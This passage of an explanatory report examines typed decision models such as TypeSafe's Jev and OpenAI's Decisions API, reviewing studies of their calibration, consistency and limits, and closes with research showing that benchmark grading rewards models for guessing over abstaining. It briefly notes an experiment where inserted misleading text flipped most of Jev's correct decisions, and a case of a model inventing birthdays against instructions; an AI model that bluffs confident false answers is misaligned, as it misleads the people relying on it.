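Ordinary code can then send the message to the payments team and apply a separate rule to escalation. The code doesn't have to interpret any text, and it can't receive a team name outside the three the caller listed.

For a choice, the model returns the most probable option along with the full set of probabilities. A score works differently. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of typed decision models, defines it as the expected level, not the most probable one. If low, medium and high count as 0, 1 and 2, the urgency score is

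$$0 \times 0.08 + 1 \times 0.20 + 2 \times 0.72 = 1.64$$

This average can mislead. If the model gave low and high a probability of 0.5 each, the score would be 1, the value for medium, even though medium had a probability of 0. Code that reads only the score would treat this even split as a medium case.

Jev evaluates each question in isolation, so no answer can influence another. TypeSafe AI presents this as an advantage, because extra questions barely change the response time and don't make the other answers worse. But nothing keeps the answers consistent. In Hume's example, the message is probably highly urgent but probably should not be escalated. There may be a good reason for that, or the two answers may conflict.

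Isolation matters more because TypeSafe recommends splitting complex questions into simple ones. To rate a startup's pitch, for example, the caller would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the results in code. The caller controls the weights, but the separate probabilities don't determine the probability that several conditions all hold. If a refund requires three conditions, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Multiplying gives 0.51, which is correct if the conditions are independent, but conditions that depend on the same message often aren't. A caller who needs a reliable probability for the refund has to test the combined rule on labelled cases, even if every individual answer is perfectly calibrated.

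### The separate confidence value

Choice and score questions also return a value called "confidence". Rastogi and Saravia describe it as a single number that summarises the probabilities, and Hume's proposed design likewise calculates it after the probabilities. A noul has no separate confidence value and doesn't need one, because the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no".

There are many ways to summarise a set of probabilities. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a study of these models' limits, uses the highest probability. Another common choice is to divide the entropy by its largest possible value and subtract the result from one. The table applies both formulas to three sets of probabilities. Jev's own formula could differ from either.

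| Probabilities | Highest probability | One minus scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If the probabilities in the first row are calibrated, "payments" is right 91% of the time in such cases. A confidence value of 0.67 would then be a valid summary, but not the chance that the answer is right. A threshold based on expected costs, such as the insurer's 0.8, should therefore apply to the probability of the chosen answer. An operator who prefers the confidence value has to recalibrate it first.

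Like any summary of the probabilities, the confidence value can't show whether an even split comes from chance or ignorance.

### What TypeSafe claims and what it withholds

Almeida claims that Jev matches existing language models on quick judgements while being about a hundred times faster and cheaper. Its stated response time is 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models. Input costs $0.042 per million tokens and output is free. Almeida also claims that the probabilities are calibrated and that similar inputs get similar answers.

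*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the launch. Most of the median response times for single requests were between about 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, which supports the claim about speed. However, Jev's answers are not fully repeatable. In one study, 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers resent identical requests.

Jev's readout assigns probabilities only to the listed options, so the model can't return a malformed answer or invent a new option, but it can still choose a false one. If a caller asks which of three cities is the capital of Australia and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.9, the answer is valid but wrong. Almeida's boldest claim, that Jev "can't" hallucinate, overstates this guarantee. 虎嗅网's *刷屏全球的AI 新顶流Jev，一句话都不说，到底怎么玩？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes it more accurately as confining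 hallucination to the options.

Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" between the definitions of two options, so that "yes" carried the definition of "no". The swap would not have affected a model that followed the definitions, but Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above chance. Jev made no type errors, which shows that valid answers can still be badly wrong.

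TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Almeida contrasts it with training on human preferences and on checkable answers, and says its goal is "epistemically honest probabilities". The name and goal suggest that the reward is based on a proper scoring rule, an approach that others use openly. But Tang and Zheng report that the reward, training data and architecture are not public. Nobody outside the company can therefore determine how much of Jev's performance comes from RLCD.

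TypeSafe also released no model card or weights, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026).

TypeSafe evaluates Jev on its own workflows, using the average answer of two leading language models as the reference. The score therefore measures agreement with those models, so if both make the same mistake, Jev scores higher for repeating it than for answering correctly.

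### What outside tests reveal about Jev's structure

Hume tried to infer Jev's architecture from about 10,000 requests, mainly by observing how the response time changed with the length of the state and the order of the questions. The proposed design starts with a causal transformer, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. It works in three steps:

1. The transformer reads the state once and stores its intermediate results in a key–value cache.
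2. Each question, with its allowed answers, forms a separate branch. A branch can read the cache but not the other branches.
3. A readout at the end of each branch turns the internal representation into probabilities.

Like an ordinary chatbot, this design reads the whole prompt first, but it stops there and avoids the slow loop of generating one token at a time. Sharing the state across questions saves more computation. With a 5,000-token report and fifty questions of 60 tokens each, separate requests would process 253,000 tokens, while reading the report once reduces that to 8,000.

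TypeSafe documents that Jev evaluates questions in parallel and in isolation. Hume considers shared computation and the direct readout well supported. The least certain part of this account, in Hume's view, is the sparse backbone, in which each token uses only part of the network. The argument for sparsity is largely that it would suit the task, which is a reason to guess that TypeSafe used it but not evidence that it did.

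Even the idea that the questions share one reading of the state is an inference. In a study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, asking Jev for 17 labels at once instead of one raised the median response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. A shared cache would produce that result, but so would sending the questions to several machines at the same time, and the researchers cautioned that network and serving delays might explain it. Rastogi and Saravia note that TypeSafe's documentation leaves open whether the questions share one pass through the network.

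The article on 虎嗅网 states that Jev is still based on a transformer, but gives no source. TypeSafe describes the model as "neither small nor an LLM". A pretrained language model with its text output removed could fit that description if "LLM" refers to the text generator rather than the backbone. The backbone is most likely a transformer, because other developers have easily reproduced the interface with one. Still, Tang and Zheng are right that public evidence can't confirm or refute TypeSafe's claims about Jev's architecture.

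### The same interface on ordinary language models

An ordinary transformer can return probabilities over listed answers without any new layers. The software labels the options A, B, C and so on, places the question at the end of the prompt, and reads the scores *z* that the model gives to those letters as the next token. It then applies softmax to the letters alone:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{l \in \text{options}} e^{z_l/\tau}}$$

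Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, the temperature *τ*. When *τ* is 1, the formula divides each letter's token probability by the total for all the permitted letters. If the permitted letters A, B and C have token probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, the results are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06.

The division also hides how much probability the model gave to tokens outside the list. Suppose the three letters have probabilities of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other 0.96 belongs to other tokens. Division turns these into 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which look like ordinary doubt among three reasonable options. Some of the missing 0.96 may reflect formatting, but some may indicate that none of the options fits. A caller can reduce the risk of missing this by adding "none of the above" to the list, if the model has learned when to use it.

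Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, trained a model for this case. The open model, from the company FLock.io, has 1.88 billion parameters and uses the readout above. They added an option to abstain to some training questions, and abstaining was right exactly when they had removed the correct answer. The model therefore could not tell whether to abstain just from seeing the option.

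The study *What Can't Jev Decide?* tested 23 open configurations with Jev's interface. Five were plain models from Qwen, a widely used family of open language models, with probabilities read from their option letters. Most of the others were Qwen models with further training on decisions. This shows that the interface doesn't require a new backbone, though it doesn't make the models' probabilities reliable.

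Tang and Zheng trace each component of the interface to earlier work. In 2020, GPT-3's developers popularised scoring possible answers by their probability. Search systems have long used language models to estimate whether a document is relevant by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false". Small text classifiers that accept new labels at the time of use also came before Jev. As far as outsiders can observe, Jev's novelty is that it combines these features in one product that returns probabilities for software to use directly.

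### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI released a close competitor in early October 2026. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the service as built with GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's general language models, and up to ten times faster than Luna through the ordinary interface. A general language model was therefore a sufficient starting point, though OpenAI may have trained it further.

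*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the same three kinds of question, with "predicate" in place of "noul", and a limit of 400 questions per request. According to *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's model also accepts images and costs 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with 4.2 cents for Jev. Neither company charges for output.

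Willison asked OpenAI's model whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0. This is probably a rounded number. An exact zero would mean that no evidence could change the answer, and a single mistake at that probability would make the log loss infinite. Jev also rounds to two decimals, but in one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, its lowest value in 2.4 million answers was 0.01. A check for a type of fraud that occurs once in a thousand cases would need steps finer than 0.01.

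### Does the readout matter?

The open models, which include Clef, Nimble and the Decision series, differ in their readouts, the parts that turn internal representations into probabilities. Clef, released by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, has the most elaborate readout. Rastogi and Saravia rebuilt each readout for a small Qwen model with 600 million parameters and added a design of their own. The table shows how many new weights each one has.

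| Model | Questions per prompt | Readout | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble | One | The language model's existing scores for the answer letters | 0 |
| Decision 3.0 | One | A trainable copy of the letter scores | 0.26 million |
| Decision 1.0 and 2.0 | One | Compares the end of each option with the end of the question | 1.05 million |
| Clef | All | Extra transformer layers over questions and options | 27.3 million |
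| Rastogi and Saravia's model | All | Measures the similarity between the question and each option | 0.53 million |

Unlike Jev, which isolates questions from each other, Clef puts them all in one prompt and uses extra layers to pass information between them. This could make related answers more consistent, but adding one question can change the answer to another. Decision 3.0 lets tokens in the state draw on the question that follows them, so the model can process the state in light of the question. But the internal representation of the state then depends on that question, so the software can't reuse it for the next one.

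Rastogi and Saravia trained all five readouts with the same backbone, 15 public data sources and training procedure. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how fast the weights change, separately for each readout. On new examples from those sources, accuracy ranged only from 81.3% to 82.0%. Their own small readout matched Clef's in half the time. Switching to a 4-billion-parameter backbone from the same family raised accuracy much more, by 4 points on familiar sources and 11 points on unfamiliar ones.

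Only the readout changed, so this is good evidence that a complex readout adds little accuracy. The readouts could still differ in calibration, though, and all five were trained for the task. Tang and Zheng describe a similar result from Yu and Yao, who found that a special decision readout was as accurate as the ordinary language-model one.

A poorly designed readout can still reduce accuracy. Yu and Yao also tried one with a fixed slot for each answer, trained on questions with at most four options, and its accuracy dropped sharply on questions with eight. Callers choose how many options to list, so the same scoring function has to work for all of them. Jev allows up to 255 options, and for long lists TypeSafe describes a procedure that first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice.

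Training data can matter far more than any of these differences. Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 7,305 questions about simulated environments such as mazes, on which their model at first scored 41%, not much above the 34% expected from chance. They then generated 60,200 new questions of the same kinds and trained the model on them, which raised its score to 84% without changing the architecture. On a subset of the benchmark, Jev scored 80% and the retrained model again scored 84%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours their model, because it had been trained on every kind of question. They also attribute the speed of their design to removing text generation, and call the effect "arithmetic rather than architectural".

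### What the design gives up

A typed decision model can't write a reply, summarise a report or propose an answer that the caller didn't think of. It also can't explain its decision, for example that an insurance claim is doubtful because it lacks a receipt. The caller can ask about each possible problem separately, but has to think of it first. If a question is vague, the model can return "more information needed" only if the caller has included that option.

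Questions with no fixed list of answers need a second model. A language model can write several candidate answers for the decision model to choose from, or write one answer and have the decision model estimate the probability that it is correct. Almeida recommends Jev for this kind of checking. The resulting probability can be useful, but a decision model choosing among candidates can only pick from those it is given, and their probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them are false.

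A model that returns no text also can't write out the steps of a problem, as a language model can. TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech. The open model from Cheng and colleagues scored 56% on multi-step arithmetic, while the language models they tested scored between 98% and 100%.

Cheng and colleagues asked their model two questions about the length of the shortest path through each of 300 mazes. The first offered five ranges of distance, a format the model had trained on. The second asked whether the distance was odd or even, which was new to it. In the mazes where the model chose the correct range, it answered the odd-or-even question correctly only 51% of the time. A model that had calculated the distance could have answered both questions, so this one had apparently learned to recognise which mazes belonged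 in which range.

More training questions of the same kind didn't solve the problem, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the limits of a single pass through a fixed number of layers. They recommend using a search program for tasks like these. An operator could also send such questions to a language model that reasons in text, but that would be slower and more expensive than using a typed decision model.

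## How well the probabilities of typed decision models hold up in tests

TypeSafe says it trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities, but it released the model without calibration figures. Outside researchers have since tested Jev on police reports, social science data, medical abstracts and requests in dozens of languages. Its probabilities usually rank answers well, but how far off they are, and even whether they are too high or too low, changes from task to task.

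### Rare events in police reports

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, ran Jev 1.13.0 on 195,857 accounts of road crashes written by Texas police officers. Sixteen of their questions asked whether an account mentioned something, such as phone use, fatigue or a wrong-way driver. Three trained coders read 400 of the accounts and answered some of the same questions, which produced 2,416 usable judgements.

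When these judgements were weighted to represent a random sample of 150,000 accounts, the right answer was "yes" 2.7% of the time, but Jev's average probability of "yes" was 4.8%. The expected calibration error was 0.0231, or about 2.3 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rate of "yes" answers. An agency that added up the probabilities to count crashes would get a total about 80% too high.

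Rafe and Das also fitted a curve that relates Jev's probability *p* to the frequency *q* with which the coders answered "yes":

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = -0.82 + 1.63 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A calibrated model would have 0 for the first number and 1 for the second, the slope. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are not extreme enough. According to this curve, a probability of 0.9 from Jev should be 0.94, 0.5 should be 0.31, and 0.1 should be 0.01.

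An operator can use such a curve to correct new answers. When Rafe and Das fitted one on half of the accounts and tested it on the other half, the calibration error fell to 0.0069. Of the eleven questions with enough positive examples for separate curves, ten improved. At the coders' median speed, each coder needed about 3.4 hours to produce the labels.

The correction worked because Jev already separated the cases well. Its Brier score was 0.0045, whereas reporting 2.7% every time would score about 0.026. But results varied by question. When Jev flagged an account as mentioning someone without a seat belt, the coders agreed only 29% of the time. For 90% of accepted flags to be correct, staff would need to read 0.8% of the flagged records with all questions pooled, but 72% of those flagged for wrong-way driving.

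Two leading language models answered the same questions and stated their probabilities in text. The table includes F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 | Calibration error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, as delivered | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 |
| Jev, recalibrated | – | 0.0069 | 0.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 |
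| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was better calibrated than Jev, even after Jev was recalibrated, but it missed more of the true cases. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and the worst calibrated. Both language models could reason before answering, which gave them the advantage of more computing time. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a model can state well-calibrated probabilities in text, without a special readout.

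### Does Jev ever return zero?

The 2.4 million answers mentioned earlier, in which Jev never gave a probability below 0.01, came from Rafe and Das's yes/no questions. Only two of those answers had a probability of 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) found the same lower limit in 4,320 other yes/no answers.

These counts don't cover choice questions, where the probabilities of all the options should add up to 1. If Jev also rounds these to two decimals, a list of more than 100 options must contain at least one zero, because 101 options at 0.01 each would add up to 1.01. Jev allows up to 255 options, so it could avoid zero in yes/no answers and still return zero for some options in a long list.

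The lower limit makes good calibration impossible for very rare events. If every probability is at least 0.01 and an event's true rate *ρ* is lower, the calibration error must be at least 0.01 − *ρ*. The official crash forms record phone use in 0.43% of cases, so Jev's error measured against them can't be lower than 0.0057. The coders found that about 0.2% of accounts mentioned a pregnancy, but Jev's average probability was 1.18%, most of it from accounts that received the minimum. Recalibration can avoid this problem by converting 0.01 into a smaller number.

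### Labels that people disagree about

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev 1.13 on harder material. They compared it with 19 language models on 15 labelling tasks, including politeness, humour, political ideology and misinformation, with at most 500 items per task. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The language models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

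Jev was right on 61% of items in the median task. Its F1, averaged over the labels, was a median of 11.6 points below that of the best language model for each task, which cost a median of 44 times as much. Jev's median calibration error was 0.157, lower than for 16 language models but higher than for three Claude models, the best of which was Claude Opus 5 at 0.066. Part of the Claude models' lead depended on how Ibrahim and Zaki grouped the answers into bins, but Opus 5 stayed ahead with every method they tried.

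Calibration error varies widely around the median. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev to be poorly calibrated on features of Indian English, but its error was only 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in their main comparison. On empathy in peer-support conversations, its error was 0.538. Jev gave 78% of those items a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of these confident answers were right. Gemini 3.8 Flash made similar mistakes on this task, so the problem is not specific to typed decision models. But a user who had checked Jev only on the dialect task would have had no warning of the problem.

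These figures use Jev's separate confidence value, not the probability of the chosen option. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives the formula for this value, where *k* is the number of options and *p*_max is the highest probability:

$$c = \frac{k\,p_{\max} - 1}{k - 1}$$

With two options and a highest probability of 0.75, the confidence value is 0.5. It is lower than the highest probability unless that probability is 1. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis with the highest probability and got a slightly higher median error of 0.168. The confidence value was better calibrated on 11 of the 15 tasks, which suggests that Jev was usually overconfident.

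Jev was overconfident on three pilot tasks, whereas its main problem in the police reports was underconfidence. To correct its confidence on the pilot tasks, Ibrahim and Zaki had to divide its log-odds by 2.66, which moves the probabilities towards 50%. For the police reports, Rafe and Das had to multiply the log-odds by 1.63, which moves the probabilities away from 50%. A correction learned from the police reports would therefore make Jev's overconfidence on the pilot tasks worse.

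Overconfidence also appeared on Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. A company's blog post reported a mean confidence of 88.1% but an accuracy of 79.5%. The calibration error is at least this 8.6-point gap, because overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others cancel out in the averages.

Language models varied just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest calibration error on the police reports, but its median error on the annotation tasks was 0.233, compared with 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

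Even so, Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which items needed a stronger model. Keeping Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sending the other items to Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a median accuracy of 67.4% at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which had a median accuracy of 67.8%.

### Whether related answers fit together

If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim is supported and 0.6 that it is not, the two can't both be right, because they must add up to 1. Someone who used them as prices for bets would pay $1.30 for two bets that together always return $1. Software with one rule for "supported" and another for "not supported" could run into a similar problem, because both rules would apply to the same claim.

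Li and colleagues looked for such contradictions, which does not require knowing the correct labels. They tested Jev 1.13 and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open language model, on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked a choice question with all three labels. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both by reading its token probabilities for "yes" and "no" and by asking it to state them.

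The table covers the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The second column shows how far, on average, the two probabilities were from adding up to 1.

| Source of the probabilities | Average gap | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Jev was clearly more consistent than Qwen, and the difference remained when Li and colleagues compared only pairs where both models gave the first statement a similar probability. However, most of the gap in Qwen's token probabilities came from a general tendency to answer "no". Labelled examples might correct some of this, but the study did not test recalibration. Asking Qwen to state its probabilities more than halved the gap, so measuring a language model's probabilities in only one way can make it look worse than it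 is.

Jev's probabilities were biased upward. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Random variation between repeated requests was far too small to explain this. Since exactly one label applies to each item, the average probability should have been 1/3, but it was 0.38. Researchers can find this calibration error without knowing any of the right answers.

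The choice question avoids this problem because its probabilities add up to 1, but they are not necessarily more accurate. Jev's yes/no and choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average. Tang and Zheng review a simulation of people's answers in which asking about each option separately and rescaling the results gave much better calibration than a choice question. A threshold chosen for one format may therefore not work for the other.

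A model's probabilities for numerical questions can also contradict each other. A quantity can't be more likely to be above 20 than above 10, so the probabilities should never increase as the threshold rises. Tang and Zheng describe an exploratory experiment in which Jev's probabilities broke this kind of rule in 25 of 48 sets of questions.

### New languages and noisy text

Operators often want to accept only answers above a confidence threshold, set so that, for example, at least 95% of the accepted answers are right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested how well such thresholds work for Jev 1.13 and five versions of Laya, an open typed decision model. The main data came from MASSIVE, a collection of short voice-assistant requests in 52 locales (regional versions of languages), and the task was to identify what the user wanted.

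The audit set a threshold for Jev on English requests and applied it unchanged to the other 51 locales. The 95% target held in only 8 of them. Some loss was likely because TypeSafe names English as Jev's main training language, but a customer who tested only in English could easily miss how large it was.

A threshold can also fail without a change of language. The simplest method is to choose a threshold that appears to meet the target on the sample. In 190 evaluations where the calibration data matched the test data, the guarantee failed in 147 with this method but held in all 190 with a method that adds a statistical safety margin. On newly collected items, however, the guarantee held in only four of six cases, even with a safety margin. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors, and a single typo could change a decision that had a probability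 of 0.9999.

Confidence still ranked the models' answers well in these tests, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96, even when the chosen threshold was wrong. This may not hold in every language. The audit cites a study of Indonesian regional languages in which Jev's calibration error did not grow, but its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration can't fix.

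Deliberate manipulation is harder to defend against. In an experiment reviewed by Tang and Zheng, a researcher added text to the input that should not have affected the right answer. Neutral text changed 2.2% of the decisions that Jev had got right, while text optimised to mislead the model changed 61.4%. In most of the changed cases, Jev gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7, so a confidence threshold would have failed to catch many of these errors.

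### Does the design or the training earn the result?

TypeSafe keeps Jev's design and training secret, so the closest available test is to compare its probabilities with those that ordinary language models assign to the options in the same questions. Ibrahim and Zaki make several such comparisons and also measure how much temperature scaling, fitted on the three pilot tasks, helps each model.

The last column of the table shows average accuracy as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. This score is higher when more answers are correct and when the correct answers have higher confidence than the wrong ones. All figures are medians over 13 to 15 tasks.

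| Model | Source of confidence | Calibration error | After temperature scaling | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Native | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.775 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stated | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stated | 0.233 | 0.076 | 0.801 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Stated | 0.312 | 0.060 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no decision training | Option probabilities | 0.217 | – | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no decision training | Option probabilities | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.445 |
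| Qwen3-0.6B, calibration training | Option probabilities | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.505 |

Three of the 19 language models had a lower calibration error than Jev before temperature scaling, and 15 did afterwards. Jev's calibration advantage over most language models was therefore easy to remove with some labelled data, even from different tasks. Its advantage in ranking answers by how likely they were to be right was harder to remove. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest calibration error after scaling, but scaling could not change which answers it was more confident in, so its probabilities remained much worse than Jev's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

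The clearest test of training compares the two small Qwen models in the last rows. They have the same backbone and readout, but an independent developer trained one of them with a method modelled on TypeSafe's. The training reduced calibration error only from 0.144 to 0.128, but it improved accuracy more, raising the median F1 from 0.278 to 0.361. The trained model still had almost no ability to rank its answers. TypeSafe's own method may work better, since the developer did not have its secret details and used a weak model.

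The most direct comparison with Jev is Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model and the larger of those not trained for typed decisions. Its option probabilities were less well calibrated than Jev's and its answers less accurate. But its median F1 of 0.550 was close to Jev's 0.581 and the highest of the open typed decision models. Ibrahim and Zaki did not report its calibration after temperature scaling, which would have made the comparison fairer.

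A test by Ren and colleagues, described by Tang and Zheng, does include recalibration. Two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to detect scam calls. The first learned to write its answer, and the researchers read the token probabilities of the possible labels. The second learned to give probabilities over the labels directly. After temperature scaling, both had a calibration error of 0.050. Their AUROCs were 0.950 and 0.972, respectively. A similar difference was not statistically significant in a comparison that used several trained copies of the second model.

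Together, these tests give little evidence that a typed readout improves calibration by itself. A good backbone, training on the task and a small set of labels for recalibration appear to matter more. Jev ranks answers well at a very low price, but the tests can't show whether this comes from its size, data, training or architecture.

### How strong the evidence is

The early studies were rushed. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's review that evaluated a model, 12 gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results. At least seven changed their design, measures or thresholds after seeing results. Only five included the option probabilities of an ordinary language model. Without that comparison, a study can't separate the benefit of the interface from the quality of the model.

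Many of the claims that Jev matches larger models came from tests that were too easy to tell them apart. In one, Jev and several language models answered the same 20 questions correctly in all five runs. On harder tests, Jev's accuracy was 5.8 points lower than a leading model's on contracts and 14.6 points lower on judging difficult pairs of answers. Small samples are another problem. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) used Jev to detect attacks in 300 records of network traffic and reported an F1 of 0.859. The F1 fell to 0.839 with two labelled examples per category instead of one, but 300 records are too few to establish that the extra examples reduced performance.

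The studies by Rafe and Das, Ibrahim and Zaki, and Li and colleagues are stronger because they report intervals, compare Jev with other models on the same items and include results unfavorable to Jev. All three also find that the probabilities are informative but biased in ways that depend on the question.

Pooling different tasks can hide these biases. In a test of detecting AI alignment failures that Tang and Zheng reviewed, Jev's calibration error was 0.047 on the pooled data but 0.168 on the median benchmark. Jev's average probability did not match each benchmark's failure rate, and these errors partly cancelled when the researchers pooled the benchmarks. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* cites one study that found Jev well calibrated on 37 datasets and another that found it consistently underconfident on a synthetic benchmark. Both results are plausible, given how much the error varies between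 tasks.

The evidence supports using Jev to rank cases within a task that the operator has checked, but not reusing a threshold for a new task or language. It does not cover new versions, because every Jev study that names a version used some form of 1.13. TypeSafe hosts the model and could change it, so an operator would need to keep a set of labelled cases and repeat the check after each update.

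## Training a language model to report calibrated confidence

Typed decision models differ from ordinary chatbots in what they output. Developers can instead keep a chatbot's transformer and written answers, and change what training rewards. If that made the chatbot's stated confidence reliable, the case for a new architecture would be much weaker.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading is why false answers survive post-training. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under it, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, data and training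 methods, so over time they select for guessing.

A language model can guess even when explicitly instructed not to. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair reply that contains a falsehood. A later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but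 its accuracy is slightly lower, so a leaderboard would rank it below o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false answers to pretraining, not grading. Their argument applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, whether or not it is a transformer. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the data are true.

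A new architecture can't supply facts that the training data barely contain, such as some people's birthdays, but it can remove other errors. For example, early language models that used only the previous two words couldn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of", while a model that uses more of the sentence often can. The argument about birthdays also applies only to a model that imitates its training text, and post-training can teach a model to abstain instead.

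### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors. For a chosen threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the expected score is 4*p* − 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) The rule is the same as the insurer's cut-off of *κ*/(1 + *κ*), except that it starts from the threshold and calculates the penalty.

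Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, a format they call an open rubric. A model that isn't told the penalty may score well only because its usual level of caution happens to suit the test. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when someone asks how much weight a lift can carry.

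An experiment on SimpleQA tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the questions both normally and with a safeguard that had it write two independent answers and abstain if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With open rubrics, it raised every model's score at every penalty. It helped even with no penalty, because the model then picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

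The results also show that stating the penalty isn't enough. To follow the rule, a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

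### Objections and adoption

The scoring recognises only three outcomes, which Kalai and colleagues concede is crude. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but is neither fully right nor an abstention. A long biography with one wrong date would count as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. Many benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a confident bluff as correct.

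Another objection is that accurate models with web search will have little left to guess about. Kalai and colleagues reply that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, and that tests counting only right answers will still reward guessing on those questions.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that developers would change their training if leaderboards changed. The SimpleQA experiment shows only which methods each scoring rule would favour. Developers could also reward abstention in training without waiting for new leaderboards.

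Adoption has been partial. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a knowledge test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company added an earlier version of the test to its main index and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. The company's version of a legal benchmark also gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. But the company still runs GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two more of the nine.

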